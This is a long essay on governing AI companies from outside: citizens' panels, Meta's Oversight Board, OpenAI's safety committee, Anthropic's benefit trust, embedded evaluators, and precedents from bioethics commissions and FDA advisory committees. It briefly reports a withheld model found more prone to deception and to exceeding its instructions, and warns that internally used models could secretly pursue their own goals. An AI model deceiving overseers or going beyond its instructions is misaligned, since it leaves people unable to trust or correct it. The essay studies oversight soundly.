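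Another forum in October 2024 asked 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. It at least reached countries that AI companies often neglect. In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal in a forum for 503 people in India and the United States. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless users had safeguards such as approving the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but names no product that any of the six companies changed because of them.

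Anthropic gave the public more say over the questions. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The organisers supplied the main question and some opening statements. Participants voted on statements through Polis, an online tool, and could add their own. The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They found that a model trained on this list was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own, and performed equally well on other tasks.

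That was a research model, so the public's list didn't replace the one behind Anthropic's commercial products. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this work on respecting disability rights. This is a small change, but it is easier to trace from the public to a product than anything in Meta's later forums. However, the participants never met to discuss anything, so their votes were closer to an interactive opinion poll than to an assembly's conclusions.

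OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) involved even less discussion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI picked the prompts, and every participant had to be able to read English. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

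OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It openly acknowledged weaknesses in the process, including that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also conceded that such a heavily automated process might not confer enough legitimacy. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This will make it harder for outsiders to trace what became of any one change.

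More recent efforts have been bigger but less like assemblies. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that an AI system conducted with Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. The users chose to take part, so people who avoid AI were missing. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, which covered the wider public, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared people would lose their jobs to AI. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions Anthropic has held with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. A company can learn a lot from these efforts, but survey respondents can't question an expert, change one another's minds or issue a joint recommendation that the company would find awkward to refuse.

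### Secrets, technical questions and time

A lottery panel is poorly suited to handling a company's secrets. It might have 40 unvetted members, and a company could hardly exclude the ones it distrusts without making the selection less random. Members could sign confidentiality agreements, but then they couldn't explain their conclusions to the public, whose trust was the reason for holding a lottery. Outside evaluators could summarize secret test results for the panel. That would be enough for some questions, though the panel would have to trust the evaluators' summary.

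Members can judge whether a chatbot should pretend to be in love with a user without knowing how to train a model. They need to know what the product does, what has gone wrong with it and what drawbacks the alternatives have. Meta's participants received a 50-page briefing. Whoever writes the briefing could steer the panel, so people who disagree with the company should write part of it and choose some of the expert witnesses. A lottery panel would still be the wrong body to decide whether a safety test measures what it is supposed to.

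Panel members need time to learn about the subject. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they worked more than 1,000 hours in total, or at least 25 hours each, roughly four times what Meta asked of its participants. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Sending the letters and drawing the panel takes further weeks or months, so a panel can't review every new model before its release. It is better suited to setting rules that will last through many releases, such as when a chatbot should tell a parent about a teenager in distress.

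### Who controls the agenda

A fair draw is of little use if the company asks only comfortable questions. All 12 topics at Meta's 2023 forum were about how chatbots should behave, including whether people should be able to use them for romance. These are real dilemmas that the company needed answers to, but it gave participants no proposal about whether to release such chatbots at all. Canning Malkin, who studies global assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments also limit what an assembly can consider before anyone has picked the members.

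Some people conclude that AI companies shouldn't run these panels. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that this requires a witness they all believe. Evaluators can't be that witness if the companies engage them and define the risk limits they work to. The same objection applies to a panel that a company pays for, briefs and questions. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, makes a narrower proposal, a randomly selected council on the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

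An independent assembly would be better for questions about the whole industry, but no one has yet shown that companies or governments would listen to it. A company's own panel is at least close to the people who can change the product. To make its panel more credible, the company could pay an outside organisation to run the draw and the meetings, and let members add their own questions. If the company wants to rule a subject out, it should have to do so publicly and in advance.

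### Standing panels, fresh panels and mixed ones

A company could keep one lottery panel for a year or two, or draw a new one for each question. Members of a standing panel have time to learn the subject and to notice when the company quietly drops something. But they also get to know the staff and may start to see problems as the company does, which is a mild form of capture. A new panel has no such ties, but it has to learn everything from the beginning and disbands before anyone knows what the company did.

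The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has combined a standing council with separate assemblies since 2019. The council's 24 residents serve for 18 months, pick the topics and follow up on the results. For each topic, an assembly of up to 50 people meets and makes recommendations. This seems the best model for an AI company to borrow, because the sponsor doesn't set the agenda and the same few people don't have to answer every question. It is also the most expensive, and a small company might reasonably settle for a fresh panel every year.

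Ireland tried a different mixture in its Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014 and had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. The politicians heard the same evidence as the citizens and could later defend the results in parliament. Critics worried that experienced speakers would dominate the discussion. David Farrell and colleagues found that the politicians' presence made little difference, apart from a slight liberal bias among the politicians. Ireland nevertheless left politicians out of its next assembly, which had 99 citizens and a chair.

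Ireland gave politicians a third of the seats, but an AI company should not do the same for its executives. Ireland's politicians came from rival parties and could contradict one another, whereas executives all work for the same company and know far more about its products than anybody else present. They should attend to answer questions and then leave before the panel discusses its advice. Members of the company's expert advisory board would be more suitable partners. Two or three of them could sit with the panel without a vote, correct technical mistakes, and later explain to the company why 40 randomly chosen people reached a conclusion that its own experts might not have.

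## Formal powers and access to information

A company can ignore even excellent advice from a lottery panel or an expert board, so some companies and lawmakers have given outsiders formal powers. The value of such a power depends on who can override it and whether its holders learn in time that they need to use it.

### Six powers, from comment to control

| Power | Example | Who can override it, and how |
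|---|---|---|
| Comment | OpenAI's well-being council | Management, by doing something else |
| Right to be consulted | Anthropic's trust, on changes to the company's safety policy (2025 version) | The company's directors, once they have listened |
| Publication | The independent mathematicians' group | Nobody can recall a published report, but a contract may let the company cut or delay it |
| Binding rulings on single cases | Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, by changing the general rule for later cases |
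| Delay or refusal | Research ethics boards (IRBs); OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No official of the institution can reverse an IRB; OpenAI's nonprofit board could presumably replace the committee's members |
| Election of directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Whoever can change the trust's terms or the company's certificate of incorporation |

The order is approximate. Electing directors is the broadest power, but it works slowly and through other people, so a right to refuse is far more useful when a company is about to release a dangerous model. Publication can also be stronger than it looks, since a company may change its plans to avoid an embarrassing report.

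### An IRB's refusal

Under section 46.112 of the federal research regulations, a university's officials may stop a study that the institutional review board (IRB) has approved, but they may not approve one that the IRB has refused. A study therefore needs approval from both. An institution that ignored the rule could lose its federal research money.

The board has to give the researcher its reasons in writing and a chance to respond, so a refusal often leads to a better study rather than no study. A sponsor can get around a refusal by taking the study to another board, and in 2006 the Food and Drug Administration dropped the idea of making sponsors disclose earlier reviews. The head of a federal department can also waive the regulations for particular research. But neither route lets a dean overrule the board, even if a grant is about to expire.

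The board's power to refuse approval is strong mainly because research can't begin without that approval. If the board hasn't seen the consent form, it can wait, and the researcher has every reason to send it. A body that can only halt work already under way has to discover the problem, obtain the evidence and act before the deadline. Whether work needs approval to begin may matter more than how strong the board's power sounds.

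### Meta's Oversight Board

Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board over particular posts, and Meta can refer cases to it. The board chooses which cases to hear and rules on a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. Meta has promised to carry out each ruling unless doing so would break the law.

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust it set up in 2019 with $130 million. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, and the trustees can't remove members for how they voted. However, Meta appointed the trustees and decides whether to add money when the trust runs low, so the board is less protected against slower forms of punishment.

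The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta may reject these recommendations. By the board's own count in 2025, Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of more than 300 recommendations. That figure includes unfinished work, and a clearer notice to users counts the same as a change in what they may post.

The board could overrule Meta on a single post, but Meta didn't need the board's consent to change rules that governed millions of posts. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct, including what users may say about immigrants and transgender people. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. Some people welcomed the changes because they thought the old rules suppressed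 legitimate opinions.

An AI company could copy the arrangement for individual decisions, such as banning a researcher's account. It would be a poor way to govern the release of a model, because that one decision affects everybody at once.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2024, OpenAI's committee reviewed the safety assessment of the company's o1 model, and OpenAI promised it regular reports on tests of later models and on problems after release. In February 2025, OpenAI said the committee had the right to delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

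That power became harder to withdraw when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a memorandum with California's attorney general lets the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The restructuring agreements also require the company to consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, so on paper the company cannot use lost revenue to justify releasing an unsafe model.

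Normally, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee has to intervene to stop a model from going ahead, so it lacks the IRB's advantage of being able to block a study by withholding approval.

Altman can't overrule the committee, but its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which helps the committee's independence.

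In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

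There appears to be no public record of the committee ordering OpenAI to hold back the model, or even voting on it. Jackson calls the decision seemingly unilateral and argues that a private company shouldn't make it. The committee may have pressed for it in private, or managers may have expected a refusal and acted first. Either would count as influence, but the public evidence shows only that OpenAI's management was willing to hold back a model, which is encouraging for other reasons. The committee will only really be tested if Altman wants to release a model and its members don't.

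### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has no vote on releases. It holds a Class T share, which earns no money but lets it elect and remove directors. Morley and colleagues describe how the number of directors it could elect was to grow from one of five to two and then three. By late 2026 it could elect four of seven. Anthropic argued that its status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to balance profit against the public interest but didn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic designed the trust to fill that gap.

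For part of 2026, the trust could elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but its directors did not hold a majority of the filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, counted six sitting directors in early October, three of them elected by the trust. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps left in May, and the trust could have restored its majority by filling it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so his side would have won a 3–3 vote against the trust's directors.

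The trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, according to loops. The 2025 version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also said that after the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided to go ahead with a model, they would send their decision and the report on the model's capabilities to the directors and the trust before proceeding. The trustees would therefore know about the decision in advance but could not refuse it.

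Anthropic's trustees can advise the company, appeal to the directors they elected, or replace those directors. Anthropic's 2026 share filing explicitly gave them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). It also isn't clear that the directors must approve a risky release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Replacing directors over a single model would probably take longer than releasing it.

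#### Who can change the trust

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the threshold. Critics worried that Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, might nearly reach it by themselves. loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation as it stood in October 2026, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

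Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the new share classes made some large investors less able to vote the trust away. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. Investors that supply Anthropic with computing power have other leverage through their contracts, though there is no evidence that they have used it to pressure the company.

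Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders hold a majority of the general vote through a single Class F share, which new share issues can't dilute. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. The trust's share never lapses, but the founders' share does if the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

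The founders' share doesn't elect the trust's four directors. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares, which votes only on a few matters. Requiring their support is safer than letting the founders act alone, since employees can refuse. But the safeguard is weak if employees admire the founders or own enough stock to share their interest in growth.

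Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but he sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That description seems fair, given the trustees' backgrounds. Knowing how to choose a sound director is still useful, since that is the trustees' main job.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

Most AI companies have nothing like the trust or the committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examines the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are their policies on managing catastrophic risks from their models. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

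The median score for risk governance, which includes oversight by directors, audits and who makes decisions, was 20%. Independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25%. Many companies did not make clear who had the final say or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as pausing development.

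A company that copied the best governance practice found at any of the 12 companies would score 75%. The gap between that score and the median was larger for governance than for any other part of the frameworks, which suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. Appointing an auditor is also easier than working out how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

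These scores rate written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but a company is unlikely to violate a promise that it "may consider" something.

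### Finding out in time

The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board depend on what the company tells it. In its 2021 case on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the board asked the company 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven of them and answered two only in part. The board had the power to overturn the suspension, but it couldn't make Facebook explain how it had treated Trump. Facebook also played down a system called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. The board learned how large the system was after the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked documents, and later said that the company hadn't been fully forthcoming.

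Early access is especially important with AI because companies use new models internally before selling them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies may use their most advanced systems only internally for months, or never release them. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could do damage inside the company, for example while helping to build its successor. They proposed one board to oversee internal use and a separate technical team to monitor it.

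OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out safeguards for three stages: containment during research, testing and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A committee that first examines a model when the company wants to sell it has missed the first two. OpenAI's committee can act earlier because, according to the OpenAI Foundation, its remit covers safety practices throughout the company. The charter of any other board should give it the same remit and require a review before employees give a new model wide access to the company's systems.

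Board members also need staff. Part-time members can't repeat thousands of tests, so they rely on somebody else's summary. OpenAI's committee hears from the company's own safety teams, so management could weaken it by reorganising those teams, without changing its legal powers. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Two or three analysts who worked only for the committee could have told its members which account was right.

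Employees often know about a problem before it appears in any report. They need a way to tell the board without asking their manager or losing their jobs. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority over them at work. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those protections don't clearly cover reports to an outside advisory board, so a company that wants staff to speak to its board should promise in the charter not to punish them for it.

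### A letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies with oversight duties. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in an investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

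The three deny leaking material about models that would be harder to monitor to The Information, a news outlet. Korbak and Balesni say their outside contacts were part of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation during it. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive message because the company had never removed her authorised access to an executive's email, and that she reported it within minutes. The three also mention allegations, which they say the company never raised with them, about a memo shared at board level.

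This is their side of the story. OpenAI is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including people who work on safety, and it may have had evidence that the three didn't know about or chose not to discuss. An outsider can't tell from a letter whether the company punished dissent or a breach of its rules. The committee could find out, if it has the right to read the personnel files and interview both sides without managers in the room. It has good reason to investigate even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who believe otherwise will stop bringing the committee bad news.

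Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect the company as well as its employees, because it is hard to discipline someone fairly for breaking a rule that was never stated.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon outside evaluation. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The programme survived, and OpenAI announced its agreements with the four embedded assessors in mid-November. However, each organisation works within an agreed scope, which may be narrower than the access Altman promised.

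Anthropic had announced its own arrangement on 15 October, giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't end its examiners' access and Anthropic can presumably end METR's.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, much like employees | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
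| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | No right to delay announced | OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger, mainly because a company can call almost anything confidential. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, while OpenAI has spread its programme across four organisations. Ranking the two companies would be premature until evaluators at both have tried to publish something damaging.

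Some redactions are reasonable. A report that explained how to get round a model's safeguards against helping people make weapons would be dangerous, and companies have real trade secrets. Evaluators should at least be free to disclose that the company removed something, and whether the missing passage affected their conclusions. There is little reason to withhold the full text from OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. The full text would give the committee independent evidence for a refusal and the trustees better grounds for replacing a director.

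### The case against strong powers

One of several good arguments against giving outsiders strong powers is legal. Directors have a duty to manage the company and can't simply hand their judgment to an outside panel and blame it if things go wrong. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company's certificate of incorporation can give some of the directors' powers to other people, but those people may then take on directors' duties and risk being sued. Many ethicists who would be willing to give advice would refuse to serve on those terms.

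This is a reason to keep the power but draft it carefully. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must already balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company and with its public purpose. A director who delayed a dangerous release would face fairly little legal risk. The risk would be greater at a company that isn't a public benefit corporation, though avoiding a catastrophe is usually in shareholders' interest too.

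Delay is a more practical objection. If a committee takes two months to review a model, a less careful rival may release something similar in the meantime, and holding up a security update could itself cause harm. A deadline of, say, 14 days would help, with a short extension if the committee gives reasons. The deadline should run from the day the committee receives the complete file, or the company would gain by sending the worst results on the last day. The company could fix an urgent fault without waiting for the review.

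Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and ordinary shareholders can't remove the trustees or the directors the trustees elect, which raises the question of who oversees the trustees. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". People who don't profit from the company may judge its risks more honestly, but they also have little to lose if their decisions ruin it.

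Fortune (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, about guardians of a company's mission who can override its investors. Fortune counts three companies that have tried this and describes one as a spectacular failure. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board for its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000, and the two later fought in court over sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Investors have some reason to fear that guardians will interpret a broad mission to suit their own politics, although three companies are too few to establish a rule, and a dispute about where to sell ice cream is very different from one about whether an AI model is safe.

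#### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI is the best-known warning that a board's legal powers may not be enough. On 17 November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this but gave little further explanation. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

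Opponents of strong board powers see the OpenAI crisis as a handful of people with no financial stake nearly destroying a valuable company over a weekend. Supporters see it as investors and employees defeating the only body that could hold the chief executive to account. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. A later independent review attributed the crisis to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the crisis is weak evidence of what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model.

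The OpenAI case is better evidence about access to information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors can't do much to oversee their company's most important product if they hear about it along with everyone else. The board also failed to share information with employees. It didn't give them the evidence behind its decision, so they had little reason to trust its accusation.

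The board also had few powers short of dismissal that it could use quickly. Directors who can only accept a chief executive's conduct or remove him will probably accept it for too long, and then cause a crisis when they act. Delaying one release, for stated reasons and a fixed time, would give employees and investors less cause to revolt than dismissing a chief executive, so a board might be able to use that power.

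## Duties to answer advice and how often governments follow it

Most advisory boards will never have the power to stop a release. Companies might accept a weaker constraint, a duty to reply to the board's advice, because they could still reject the advice if they did so publicly, by a deadline and with reasons. The US government took on such a duty in the 1970s, and its record shows fairly well what the duty can achieve and how it fails.

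### The National Commission and its response clause

In 1972 newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing untreated syphilis in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and had denied them penicillin. Two years later Congress created the National Commission, a body that would recommend ways to protect people who take part in medical and behavioural studies. The health secretary appointed its 11 members, five of whom were researchers.

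Section 205 of the U.S. *National Research Act* (1974) gave the secretary 60 days to publish each of the commission's recommendations and invite comments, then 180 days to decide whether to act. The secretary could reject a recommendation but had to publish that decision "together with an adequate statement of the reasons".

The commission's first report, on research involving fetuses, came out in May 1975, and by July the department had turned it into binding regulations. *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes this "startling speed" to the clause. There are other explanations. The same Act barred the secretary from funding most research on living fetuses until the commission had made its recommendations, so scientists were waiting for an answer. The department had also proposed similar rules in 1973 and 1974, which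 caused an uproar. When the commission recommended much the same thing, all sides praised it. On this topic the commission seems to have contributed more legitimacy than new content.

Its reports on prisoners and children also led to regulations. The secretary had to publish each report and take comments, and the department then had to draft a rule, take more comments and issue the final text. The department proposed rules in response to the report on people in mental institutions but never finished them, which the Office of Technology Assessment considers a violation of the law. By then the commission had closed, leaving nobody whose job was to complain, and the department had begun to ignore the clause.

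The clause was also limited to recommendations made under one section of the Act. Congress had ordered a broad study of the implications of new biomedical research under the next section, so the secretary did not have to respond to it. The study had little effect, though it was weak and might have had little effect even if the secretary had been required to respond.

### Whether the clause made the difference

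The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that whether and how the recipient must respond to a commission probably matters more than how the commission reports. It listed response requirements as one of six factors in the success or failure of bioethics commissions, along with money and staff, the mandate, appointments, location in government and the intended audience. *Society's Choices* (1995), from the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the government, suggested that the National Commission's success might have been impossible without the clause requiring a response.

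Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, surveyed former members and staff of the National Commission, where he had worked. Twelve replied, and none mentioned the clause when explaining why reports succeeded. They credited open debate, hard work, good evidence and the chairman. People tend to credit their own efforts, and Gray thinks the staff may have taken the clause for granted. He still considers the clause particularly important for recommendations about regulations.

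A second body, the President's Commission, worked on a wider range of medical issues from 1980 to 1983. Some of its former staff told Gray that its report on compensating people injured in research failed because the government had no duty to respond. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the law creating the commission did have a response clause, and the commission made few specific recommendations that an agency would have had to answer. If the staff had forgotten the clause ten years later, it probably had little influence on their work.

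The President's Commission was still very influential. Congress hadn't asked for its report on when patients may refuse life-sustaining treatment, but the court cases Gray searched cited it 36 times. Most states adopted the commission's definition of death. Judges and state legislators had no duty to reply to the commission, but they had hard cases to decide and welcomed a respectable answer.

The best evidence for a response clause is what happened to the Ethics Advisory Board, which served the same health department. The National Commission had recommended a permanent board, and in 1978 the secretary created one rather than publish reasons for refusing. The new board had no response clause of its own. In 1979 it set out conditions for funding research on in vitro fertilisation, and the department did nothing. In 1980 the department disbanded the board, although its own regulations required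 the board to review such research before the government could fund it. This in effect banned the funding, and the government never had to justify the ban. The National Institutes of Health estimated that scientists held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because there was no board to review them.

These are only a few bodies, and they differed in much more than their response clauses. Still, the clause seems to have helped when a commission made specific recommendations to one official and still existed to follow up. The United States has often had no such commission. Wolf, Charo and colleagues note in *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission* that it has lacked one since 2017.

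### Drug committees and the trouble with agreement

Researchers can count far more cases at the FDA, the US drug regulator, because its advisory committees vote in public on drugs and medical devices before the agency makes its own decision. A 2019 study by Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross in the *Milbank Quarterly* covered 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee, for example by refusing a product the committee had supported. Departures were more common when the committee was divided.

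A later study found the opposite pattern. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and reported in 2023 that the FDA had approved 97% of those that received a favourable vote and about a third of those that received an unfavourable one. The results may differ because the two studies covered different products and decisions. The cutoff date for counting approvals can also matter, since a company may win approval years after an initial refusal.

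The 78% agreement in the first study doesn't measure the committees' influence, because agreement would be high even if the FDA never listened to them. Suppose the committee and the agency each favour 80 of every 100 products, and each ignores both the other and the evidence. They will both say yes to 64 products (80% of 80) and both say no to four (20% of 20), so they will agree on 68 of the 100. In reality both read the same trials, which should raise agreement further.

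The FDA also decides which products to send to a committee and what to ask about them. In November 2020 it asked a committee whether trials showed that aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, worked. Ten of the 11 members said no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced a protein in the brain that might be connected to the disease. The agency gave this reason publicly but had not asked the committee to vote on it. Three members resigned after the approval.

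A committee can also influence decisions in ways its votes don't show. A manufacturer that expects a hostile committee may run another trial first, and the FDA may approve a drug for fewer patients because of doubts that members raised before voting yes. To measure a committee's influence, someone would have to record what the agency or AI company intended to do before it heard the advice.

### What became of the assemblies' recommendations

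Citizens' assemblies usually make many recommendations, and other people get to change them before anything happens.

Ireland's assembly on abortion is the most commonly cited success. In April 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposals, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66.4% to 33.6%. The law that followed allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks. But parliament left out some recommendations. For example, 80% of the members had also wanted abortion to be lawful for serious fetal abnormalities that aren't fatal, and the law has no separate ground for those. Polls had shown support for some change before the assembly met, so the assembly wasn't the only cause of the result. It probably gave nervous politicians the confidence to go further than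 they had planned.

A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, recommended in 2021 that the constitution should recognise families not based on marriage and replace its language about women's duties in the home. It wanted the state to be obliged to take reasonable measures to support care. Under the government's wording, the state would only "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024 voters rejected the amendment on families by 67.7% and the one on care by 73.9%. Some disliked the idea and others the weakened wording, so the result doesn't show how they would have voted on the assembly's version.

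British Columbia kept its promise to put its assembly's proposal to voters. In 2004 the assembly's members chose a new voting system by 146 votes to seven. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported it, with majorities in 77 of 79 districts, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. Supporters of the threshold can reasonably say that a province shouldn't rewrite its electoral rules on a narrow vote, although 57.7% would be a landslide in most elections. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%.

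France has seen the most argument over how to count the proposals a government has followed. Its climate convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", and he accepted all but three. In 2021 ministers said they had carried out more than 100, at least in part, or were doing so. Reporterre, an environmental news site, judged that the government had taken up only about 10% unchanged and had rejected more than half. The convention's members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

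### One French proposal, counted six ways

Ministers and critics reached such different totals because they counted different things. The convention proposed ending domestic flights by 2025 on routes where a train took less than four hours and was a satisfactory alternative. The law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours and exempted connecting passengers. When the ban took effect in 2023, it covered three routes, from Paris-Orly to Bordeaux, Lyon and Nantes. Air France had already given those up in 2020 because the government made it a condition of a pandemic rescue. Ministers announced that condition weeks before the convention voted on its final proposals.

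| Question | Answer for short flights |
|---|---|
| Did the president accept the proposal? | Yes, as one of 146 |
| Did the government adopt it in full? | No |
| Did it adopt a weakened form? | Yes, with a limit of two and a half hours instead of four |
| Had it already planned this? | Largely, under the terms of the Air France rescue |
| Did it refuse any part with reasons? | Yes, because ministers said that a four-hour limit would isolate regions such as the Massif Central |
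| Did the convention change what happened? | Perhaps, since the law also stopped other airlines from taking over the routes |

The last question, about influence, is the hardest to answer. Convention members had spent months discussing transport before the rescue, so the government may have borrowed the idea from them. The ban on other airlines may also have come from the government's wish to protect Air France. A fair count would list this proposal under "weakened" and "mostly already planned", and note that the convention may have had some effect.

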